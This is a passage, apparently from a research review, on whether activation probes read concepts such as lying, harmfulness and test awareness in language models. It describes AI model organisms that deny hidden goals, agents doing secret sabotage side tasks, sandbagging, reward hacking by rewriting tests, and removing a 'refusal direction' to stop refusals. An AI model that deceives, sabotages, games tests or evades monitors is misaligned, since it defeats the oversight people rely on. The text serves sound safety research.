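Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. A detector that caught 5% of lies and left 99% of honest replies unflagged would score 0.52. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that its scores still partly separated lies from honest replies, but its threshold, which was set using ordinary requests, was almost useless on the new models.

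The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. The Apollo probe also did badly when the researchers gave the original Qwen models the gender secret as an instruction in the prompt. It had learned from false facts, and denying knowledge is a different kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so the models' training probably made the lie harder for it to read. The language model that read the chain of thought kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for lies that were visible there.

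### Sabotage by agents

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, suspected that earlier probes had been trained on too little data, with too little variety. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, including conversations, deception games and agents that misreport what a tool returned. To avoid arguments about intent, they looked only for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. Half of the transcripts contain one. Almost all of the falsehoods contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, so the labels do not depend on which model is being studied. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

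About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply that is either true or false. This format lets the researchers use a probe for falsehoods to detect other misconduct. After an agent takes an action, they append the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and run the model twice, once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No". If the agent has secretly done something the user did not ask for, "No" is the lie. They score each step by the difference between the probe's two readings, which cancels the effect of anything in the transcript that raises both.

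In two sets of simulated jobs, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, each agent had a harmless main task, and some also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. The probes had to distinguish steps taken after an agent began its side task from its earlier steps and from the steps of honest agents. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. Among language models that read the agents' actions without their reasoning, the best reached 0.977 and 0.976.

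Those differences are larger at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice. With false alarms at 1% of steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, an open Chinese model used as a monitor. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the monitors did not see the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, whereas an agent's hidden states can carry information from it. The researchers also set each detector's threshold on the test data, which makes all the detectors look better than they would in use, when an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. Even with false alarms at 1% of steps, an honest agent that takes 50 steps would set off at least one alarm about 39% of the time if the errors were independent.

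Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on between 3,000 and 153,000 transcripts, always with equal numbers of each of 28 kinds, and performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising at the largest size. This is somewhat surprising, because *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which probes stopped improving after a certain amount of data, while new kinds of data continued to help. Each of the 28 kinds may be varied enough that more examples still add something new.

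Every probe also did far worse on the smallest model of each family than on the larger ones. The design of the probe mattered less, except on Kimi K3. On most of the larger models, an average of simple linear probes scored within 0.05 of the most elaborate designs, but on Kimi K3 it scored 0.89, while the two designs that read many tokens and layers together scored 0.98. So a simple probe is usually enough, but it would be risky to assume it always will be.

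Most of the training transcripts were simple and artificial, and only 5.5% contained written reasoning. FAR.AI has since released *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic dataset of more realistic agent scenarios from several domains, to train new probes and test the existing ones on larger models.

### Hidden goals and political falsehoods

In the sabotage tests, a careful reader of the whole transcript could in principle have spotted the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases where that is impossible, because the same words are a lie from one model and the truth from another. They used seven of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms and trained an eighth. Each model denied both a goal it had and goals it did not have, and the probe had to distinguish the false denials from the true ones.

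The probes reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with gender secrets, and only 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths. That model may not represent underperformance as its goal when someone simply asks about it. When the researchers added an example of its underperformance to the conversation, the score rose to 0.93.

These numbers are much better than Cooney and colleagues' results on the same models, but a simpler readout did just as well. The researchers compared the probability the model gave to the reply that admits the goal with the probability it gave to the denial. A model that denies a goal every time may still give the admission a probability of 2% when it is lying and 0.1% when it is not, which is enough to rank the cases. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. The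 probabilities of the model's answers, and not only the chosen word, therefore hold about as much information about hidden goals as the probe can find, whereas for insecure code the hidden states held much more than the answers. In the sabotage tests, the best probes beat this method.

In the model that FAR.AI itself trained, the probe's accuracy depended heavily on context. If the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. If the user is on the free tier, it behaves normally. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free setting the model takes on a persona that does not believe it has the goal, so its denial is not a lie. If so, the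 probe is right not to flag it, but questioning the model only as a free user would not reveal how it treats enterprise customers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also studied lies that had not been trained into the models for the experiment. Models developed in China often repeat official positions on politically sensitive questions. The researchers collected answers to 90 such questions from six models and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether they were deceptive. All of their probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. However, the researchers had discarded every answer that the judge scored between 10 and 90 out of 100, so the probes only had to separate clear falsehoods from clear truths. Evasive half-answers, which are probably common on these topics, would be harder to classify.

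### One kind of deception or many

These results raise the question of whether deception is one thing that a single probe can learn. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) divides it into 16 types and trains a probe for each. On synthetic examples, 12 of the 16 probes beat a general probe at detecting their own type. Some were nearly perfect, with the evasion probe reaching an AUROC of 0.999. But for half of the types, the type's own probe was not among the best three, so the 16 categories don't closely match what the probes detect.

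Similar problems arise without probes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. On types of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't read pictures made of text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess, where a model again pretends to be less capable than it is. It did not work on factual lies. The detectors seem to have learned to recognize particular situations.

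Hopkins and colleagues found that mixing more types of lie into the training data didn't help, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI got good transfer from a very broad mixture. The studies differ in too many ways to say why. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more examples, read hidden states directly, and had cleaner labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their own labels, about a quarter changed. Training on examples wrongly labeled as lies makes it harder for a detector to learn a general idea of lying.

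### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. A coding agent might rewrite the tests so that its broken program passes. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Bergen and colleagues, in which probes detect reward hacking in coding environments. Reward hacking need not involve a lie, because an agent can change the tests openly. A falsehood probe would therefore need the follow-up question to give the agent something to lie about, and the agent would also have to represent what it did as something the user had not wanted. A probe trained on examples of reward hacking does not need either condition.

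### Awareness of being tested

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried to read from Llama 3.3 70B's activations whether the model represents its situation as a test. They built most of their directions from differences in mean activations. One of the best came from simple pairs of prompts that asked "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" and ended with the letter for yes in one version and the letter for no in the other. The researchers then applied this direction to separate texts, some from tests and some from real use.

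The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584, and one that counted special characters scored 0.598, so the probe detected more than these superficial cues. Another direction reached 0.829, but its training data came from the same collection as the test data. Both scores are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best of 80 layers using the same texts used to compute the scores.

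They then ran the probe on four sets of prompts that other researchers use to test models for deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one set as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. If the model recognises these prompts as tests, its good behaviour on them is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. But the probe also tended to label highly structured prompts as tests, and it mislabelled maths questions from real users that resembled benchmark problems, so some of the high percentages may reflect the format of the prompts.

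On some evaluations, natural language autoencoders found far fewer signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. This doesn't conflict with the probe's results, because a probe with a threshold must classify every prompt as a test or not, even if the model represents nothing about being tested, while a text description mentions a test only if the idea is prominent enough. The probe's percentages are therefore better for comparing sets of prompts than for estimating how often a model represents that it is being tested.

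### Probes in deployed systems

Developers have started to use probes in products, mainly to detect misuse. Google DeepMind's work on Gemini is one example. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which combines hidden states from several layers and scores text as it streams. Users send products more varied inputs than any benchmark contains, and probes can do badly on inputs unlike their training data. The Gemini probe, for example, failed on very long prompts.

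The scores below are therefore best read together with the last column. AUROC and F1 are different measures, so they can't be compared directly.

| Concept | Model | Test data | Score | Did the test data differ in kind from the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content (Jiao and colleagues) | Qwen3 4B | Seven safety benchmarks | F1 86.7 | No |
| Prompt injection, from attention (*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*) | Average over several models | Single prompts | AUROC 0.97 | Slightly: training text was synthetic |
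| Prompt injection, from attention (same source) | Average over several models | Agents using tools | AUROC 0.57 | Yes |
| Instructed lies, Apollo probe (Cooney and colleagues) | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 27B | Trivia answers | AUROC 0.91 | Slightly: new prompts and facts |
| Trained lies, Apollo probe (same source) | Model organisms built on the same models | Denials of hidden behaviour | AUROC 0.75 | Yes |
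| Sabotage (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Large open models, best result | SHADE-Arena | AUROC 0.987 | Yes, though training included some tool use |
| Hidden goals (same source) | Eight model organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B | True and false denials of a goal | AUROC 0.63 to 0.997 | Yes |
| Political falsehoods (same source) | Six models, excluding the smallest | Clearly true or false answers to 90 questions | AUROC 0.98 or higher | Yes |
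| Being tested (Nguyen and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | Texts from tests and real use | AUROC 0.816 | Yes, but the test data also determined the layer |

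## Does the readout track the concept or something that accompanies it?

A probe is trained to separate two sets of text, and the sets usually differ in more than the concept. The two sets of triage messages, for example, also have different authors. If the test data have the same flaw as the training data, the probe's score won't reveal it.

### Three wrong probes for one dataset

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for harmful requests on 200 harmful prompts from a safety benchmark and 200 harmless ones from a general set of instructions. The harmful prompts are about poison, theft and fraud, begin with "How do I" and are about ten words long. The harmless ones are requests for poems, recipes and summaries, begin with "Write" or "Summarise" and are about forty words long. A probe that detects only the topic, only the opening words or only the length could reach an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out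 prompts from these two sources.

Matched pairs can expose such probes, because a probe that relies on a property the two requests share will give both the same score.

| Harmful request | Harmless request | Probes it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| How do I poison my neighbour's dog? | How do I tell if my neighbour has poisoned my dog? | Topic, opening words |
| How do I get hold of a stolen passport? | How do I bake a loaf of sourdough bread? | Opening words, length |
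| Write a message that tricks Ann into sending me money. | Write a message that thanks Ann for sending me money. | Topic, opening words, length |

The length probe gets the first pair right only because the harmful request is shorter. The last pair is the only one that all three probes get wrong, and a probe that reacts to the word "tricks" would still get it right. A useful test set therefore needs many pairs, with requests that are harmful in different ways.

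### Malicious prompts from new sources

Real probes can have much the same fault. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset, using models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but fell to between 0% and 43%, worse than random guessing, on two malicious benchmarks that the probes had not seen. It was 79–95% on harmless prompts from a new source.

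Each of these test sets contains only one class, so a badly placed threshold could explain part of the drop, but not all of it. One probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged about 10% of the new harmless prompts and none of the malicious prompts in the HarmBench benchmark, so the prompts it scored highest were all harmless.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier using only the words and short phrases in each prompt. It reached 84–100% accuracy on the original datasets, mostly above 95%, so the probes did not need more than wording to tell the prompts apart. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63–92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified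 83–100% of them correctly. Alarming vocabulary also misled the probes, which flagged 40–80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

The rewriting experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The instructions to GPT-4o asked for similar-sounding substitutes and suggested "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of the rewrites must have been unlike any normal request. But the main result doesn't depend on those rewrites.

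When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time. This is the reverse of the pattern for insecure code. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a concept.

Training on more sources seems to help a great deal. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 benchmarks and always tested on one left out of training. They cite earlier work by Fomin in which leaving a dataset out lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.16, which is serious but not a collapse. Dataset-specific features did not account for the gap in that work, so such shortcuts may not be the whole explanation.

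David and Fomin reduced the loss by adding a short instruction to classify the user's message after it, and reading the hidden state there. This raised average AUROC by up to about 0.04. In the two models that gained most, asking for the unexplained labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the gain didn't come from naming the concept. David and Fomin claim only that their readout transfers better, not that it reads harmfulness.

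### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed because it is powerful enough to memorise its task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kinds of probe on these tags. A probe can learn the random tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

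| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task, but it memorises so well that its score is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. This is a good argument for simple probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the ideal model for the control task is a pure memoriser.

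A bigger limitation for safety concepts is that high selectivity doesn't rule out a confounder. The length probe in the invented example would have excellent selectivity, because length doesn't help a probe learn random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the hidden states genuinely encode the target property. A control task has to target the confounder that the researcher suspects.

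*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will help a model when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position in the chain. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had found more than position.

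Even when a probe reads exactly the intended property, that property may be a by-product. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version on only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still recover the tense of new sentences from one such network 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors. When training began from random vectors instead, both figures fell to about 63%, still well above the 50% expected by chance. Similarly, a language model's hidden states could encode the harmfulness of a request merely because they encode its wording.

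### Can a probe read beliefs?

Lie probes face an extra difficulty because they are supposed to reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an existing truth probe on LLaMA 30B. It classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts correctly, but only 37–41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%.

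A better probe could fix that, but their conceptual objections would remain. To train a truth probe, researchers need statements whose labels nobody disputes. Such statements tend to be widely believed and easy to check, so a probe that tracks "true and easy to verify online" would match every label. It would go wrong on statements that nobody can check, which are the ones for which people most want a lie detector.

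Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that logical consistency cannot single out truth either. For any statement x and any property B, such as being commonly believed,

Pr(x and B) + Pr(not x, or not B) = 1

A probe could assign a statement the probability that it is both true and commonly believed, and assign the statement's negation the remainder. The two would sum to 1, as the method requires, but the probe would not be tracking truth alone. In tests, such probes were right only 50–57% of the time, where 50% is the lowest possible score. Most had learned to detect negation, even though each group's average had been subtracted as usual.

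Levinstein and Herrmann also question whether an accurate probe reflects the model's own view. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market can forecast it perfectly by reversing his predictions. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or invest according to them. A probe could likewise extract correct answers from a model without reflecting its view, because training adjusts the probe until it is right, regardless of how the model treats the same information.

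Models may still have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann think that tracking the truth could well help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is an empirical question. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they proposed four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A better probe could meet the first three, but the fourth depends on whether the model uses the representation.

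One way to check whether a readout tracks truth is to test it where truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces three datasets, each built around a different conflict. In the first, the true answer is the less likely continuation, because earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers. In the second, the true answer contradicts what a character in the prompt privately believes. In the third, it disobeys an instruction. For example, when the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its reply is either "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, or "[11]", which is false but obeys it.

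On the third test, using Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, so they mostly ranked obedient falsehoods as more truthful than disobedient truths. The exception gave inverted scores on other tests. The "did you lie?" probe that Cooney and colleagues developed scored 1.0 on the first test and 0.14 on the third.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple facts, their negations, and questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly. It scored 1.0 on all three tests. They note that this is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate truth from these confounders. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe also scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.17 on answers given under a role-played persona, so there is probably at least one more confounder to find.

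Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because people can mislead without saying anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) gives the example of answering a question about Broadcom's industry with "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs". A truth probe on Gemma 2 9B flagged 84% of lies, 47% of misleading answers that weren't false, and 18% of honest answers. When Berger trained the probe on statements that answered a question in a short dialogue, it flagged 80% of lies, 64% of misleading answers and 5% of honest ones. This probe was better at detecting deception, but its training labels still concerned only truth, so it apparently tracks something besides truth, perhaps how well an answer fits its question.

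### One direction or many?

So far we have assumed that there is one thing to find. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, tested this for deception by having models argue for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions. They trained a probe with weights w to tell the two kinds of argument apart, and then removed its direction from every hidden state:

h′ = h − ((h·w) / (w·w)) w

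Repeatedly training a new probe on what was left and removing that direction too reduced accuracy to chance. This took about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B.

Repeatedly removing a probe's direction and training a new probe can find several directions for one concept, so the nearly 100 directions found in Qwen 14B don't necessarily represent nearly 100 kinds of deception. The imaginary triage model from earlier adds urgency in the single direction (1, 0) but mixes it with tone. The best probe direction was (1, −1). Removing it leaves the urgent messages at (2.5, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) and the routine ones at (1.5, 1.5) and (−2.5, −2.5). A second probe along (1, 1) still ranks three of the four urgent-routine pairs correctly, so the procedure finds two directions for urgency. With thousands of dimensions and many correlated properties, it could find far more.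 Boxo and colleagues also acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be true deception.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite result for harmfulness. They divided it into 55 subconcepts, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, and trained a probe for each on Llama 3.1 8B. In every layer but one, a single dimension was enough to account for 95% of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors.

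This doesn't show that the subconcepts are all the same. Suppose each probe's weights are the sum of a shared vector of length 5 and a perpendicular, subconcept-specific vector of length 1. The shared direction then accounts for at least 25/26, or 96%, of the total squared length, even if the 55 specific vectors all point in different directions. Shah and colleagues also found that new probes remained accurate after removing the original directions, much as Boxo and colleagues did for deception. The two results are compatible because probes can share one dominant direction while plenty of related information lies outside it.

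The shared direction may not be harmfulness, either. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts, and all the probes used the same small set of harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Whatever distinguishes a question about harm from an Alpaca instruction would show up in all 55 probes. Average accuracy fell from 90% on held-out prompts to 65% on new datasets. The probes for weapons and for data theft also both gave some of their highest scores to "the", "Talal" and "Halifax", which are hard to connect with harm.

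### Does the readout survive a "not"?

Negation is a useful test because adding "not" reverses a statement's meaning and changes almost nothing else. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) paired safe statements with harmful ones. Some pairs differ only by a "not", while others use different wording, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead".

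They add "Yes" and "No" to each statement and fit a probe by contrast-consistent search, which gives four probabilities per pair: s₁ and s₀ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h₁ and h₀ for the harmful one. The contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = s₁h₁ + s₀h₀

If s₁ is 0.92 and h₁ is 0.14, with s₀ and h₀ making up the remainder to 1, the index is 0.20. If s₁ is 0.85 and h₁ is 0.88, it is 0.77. A second measure, polar consistency, checks whether accepting the safe statement goes with rejecting the harmful one:

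PC = ±½[(s₁ − h₀)² + (s₀ − h₁)²]

The sign is negative if changing "Yes" to "No" reverses which statement the probe scores higher. Values near zero are good, but a probe that always outputs 0.5 also gets zero, so the researchers report accuracy as well.

In the larger of the 16 models tested (2 to 9 billion parameters), 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with only 1.6% in the smaller models. Even at that accuracy, the larger models' median contradiction index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 that a probe gets by always answering 0.5.

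As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt". In the larger models this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while switching between negated and reworded pairs changed it by only 0.07. This is good evidence that the readout depended on the negation. But the safe statements are usually also the true and socially acceptable ones, so the probe could be tracking any of these properties. A probe that consistently gave the harmful statements the higher score would also get an equally good contradiction index.

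### Checks before naming a probe after a concept

Each of these failures suggests a check. For a probe that is supposed to read danger in patients' messages, a researcher could do the following:

1. Train one classifier on word counts and another on message length. If either comes close to the probe, the dataset is too easy to show what the probe reads.
2. Have the same physician write an urgent and a routine version of each case, with similar symptoms, tone and length, and test whether the probe ranks the urgent one higher.
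3. Reverse the likely confounders by testing on calm urgent messages and distressed routine ones. A probe that reads tone will score below 0.5.
4. Give each clinic a random label and train a control probe to predict it. If this works, the hidden states reveal where a message came from, and the danger probe may be using that.
5. Leave entire clinics out of training, and report missed emergencies and false alarms at a threshold chosen in advance as well as AUROC.
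6. Negate and paraphrase. The score should fall when "I have chest pain" becomes "I have no chest pain", and stay about the same when only the wording changes.

The third check is probably the most informative, because the concept and its correlate predict opposite results. It works only for correlates that somebody has thought of, so the fifth check is needed to catch some of the rest. If a probe passed all six checks, we could justifiably say that it reads danger in messages like these. We would need to run the checks again before extending the claim to another language or a different kind of patient.

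## Does the model use what can be read out?

Even if a probe passes all six of these checks, the triage model might not rely on anything the probe reads when it writes its replies. Saying that a model uses a representation is a causal claim. It means that the model would have behaved differently if this part of the hidden state had been different and everything else had been the same. Testing that claim requires intervening on the hidden state.

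### Three tests of use

Let v be a direction of length 1 that seems to represent danger, and let h be a hidden state. Researchers can intervene in three ways:

- Addition, or steering: h′ = h + αv
- Removal: h′ = h − (v·h)v
- Swapping: h′ = h − (v·h)v + (v·h*)v

Here h* is the hidden state at the same layer and a matching token while the model processes a different input. Suppose an urgent message scores 3 along v and a routine version scores 1. Adding 4v to the urgent message's hidden state raises its score to 7, removing its component along v sets the score to 0, and swapping in the routine version's component sets it to 1. All three edits leave the part of the hidden state perpendicular to v unchanged.

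Addition shows whether pushing the hidden state along v can change the reply. The push may change it even if the model normally ignores v, because a score of 7 might never occur in ordinary text and later layers could react to it unusually. Removal shows whether the reply normally depends on v. Swapping shows whether the difference between two real messages' scores along v explains why their replies differ, and it uses only scores that real messages produce. Researchers can also swap the scores along several directions at once, or the whole hidden state, as in the experiment that replaced Chicago with Toronto.

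Any large change to a hidden state can disrupt a reply, so each test needs a comparison with random directions that change the hidden state by the same amount. The amounts are easy to match when adding a direction, but removal tests can easily get this wrong. A hidden state of 3,584 numbers with length 100 typically scores less than 2 along a random direction (100/√3,584 is about 1.7). If it scores 12 along v, removing v changes it about seven times as much as removing the random direction, and v might look important for that reason alone.

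A direction can pass the addition test and fail the removal test. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* compares the two tests for refusal and sycophancy in four model families. In Gemma 2, subtracting more and more of a difference-in-means direction steadily reduced refusals, but removing the direction raised them by 3 percentage points. The suggested explanation is that the direction mostly captured a correlated property, such as formality or sentence length, and only a small part of what the model used. After the direction was corrected for variation within each class, removing it cut refusals by 17 percentage points. In 5 of the 22 tests, however, neither the original nor the corrected direction changed the behaviour as expected when removed.

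### Harmfulness and refusal

Models mostly refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two kinds of request could represent either the request's harmfulness or the model's coming refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single such direction in each of 13 open chat models. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it largely stops the model from refusing harmful ones. They call it the refusal direction because of these effects, but acknowledge that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead.

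To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at harmful instructions that the model wrongly accepted and harmless ones that it wrongly refused. They compared the hidden states of these instructions with those of refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones. They made the comparison at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because a chat model's prompt ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The researchers had noticed that models might stop refusing a request when these fixed tokens were missing, so something relevant to refusal seemed to happen there.

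| Instruction | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused it | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The hidden states tended to group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by what the model was about to do at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also report that the two directions had little in common, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

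This shows that researchers can read harmfulness and refusal separately, but not that the two play different roles in the model. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so the harmfulness direction could just be a second way to trigger refusals.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

The reply inversion task is meant to rule this out. Normally, harmfulness and refusal push the reply the same way. The task makes them push in opposite ways by turning the instruction into a question about harm: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." For a harmful request, the correct answer now begins with a word that usually signals agreement. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

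| The user wants to | Unaltered model | After a change along the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about whether a request could cause harm. For the cake request, it turns "No" into "Certainly", which a direction that only triggered refusals would not be expected to do. The refusal direction's effect on the cake request is less informative, because the answer was already "No" and a push towards "No" could not change it. The bomb request is a better test, because if the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. Instead, the model answered that a request to make a bomb could not cause harm.

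A LessWrong commenter, jamies, asked what "refusal" meant in this experiment. In the ordinary steering tests, the researchers counted replies that contained stock phrases such as "Sorry". In the inversion task, they seemed to count the answer "No". But answering "No" to a question is different from refusing to answer it. If the refusal direction mostly produces "No" in this task, jamies argued, it may not really control refusal.

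The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" answers. They said the name "refusal direction" mainly described the direction's function, and that the direction may work shallowly, by making words associated with refusal more likely. They left open whether models have any further concept of declining to answer. When the commenter asked what would happen without the instruction to choose between "Certainly" and "No", the researchers replied that the results could be mixed, with the model sometimes declining and sometimes answering something like "No".

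The evidence for a separate harmfulness direction rests on the "Certainly" answers, so the objection doesn't weaken it. But the objection matters for repairs. If the refusal direction mainly promotes words like "No", strengthening it in a triage model might make the model answer "No" correctly to "Can this wait until Monday?" but wrongly to "Could this be a heart attack?"

### What refusal depends on in four models

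If harmfulness and refusal are separate, how much of what a model represents about right and wrong affects its decision to refuse? Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied this in four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and used swap tests in three of them.

The swap tests use pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help with embezzling an employer's money and one for help with managing it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson swaps information from one request into the model's run on the other, just before the model answers. The result is a shift in the hidden state along two directions, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. The test is then repeated with the swap confined to k directions that distinguish moral from neutral text:

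R(k) = shift from swapping k moral directions / shift from the full swap

In OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the results over 42 pairs were:

| Moral directions swapped (k) | R(k) for moral judgement | R(k) for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping random directions had almost no effect on moral judgement or refusal. Swapping more moral directions accounted for more of the shift in moral judgement, but the share of the shift in refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Swapping a single harm direction accounted for 0.33 of the shift in refusal, so the wider moral information seems to add little. OLMo apparently represents a good deal of moral information that it doesn't use when refusing requests.

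The evidence for this contrast is only suggestive. In a direct comparison, refusal and judgement differed by 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The test also measures shifts in hidden states, not refusals. OLMo would be a poor subject for a behavioural test, because it refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a graded series.

The other models don't all behave like OLMo. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the shift in refusal and 0.79 of the shift in judgement, while the harm direction alone accounted for 0.59 of the shift in refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on broad moral information. Qwen 2.5 7B's results fell between OLMo's and Llama's, but there were too few pairs to draw a firm conclusion. For GPT-OSS 20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model, the evidence that refusal depends on harm is only correlational.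 A repair that relies on a link between moral judgement and refusal might work in Llama but fail in OLMo.

The effect also depends on the layer. At layer 16 of Llama, swapping in harmful content shifted the hidden state towards refusal, but swapping it out had no clear effect, though it did at earlier layers. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that Llama's refusal is already determined by layer 16. Someone who tested only that layer could wrongly conclude that removing harmful content doesn't affect whether Llama refuses.

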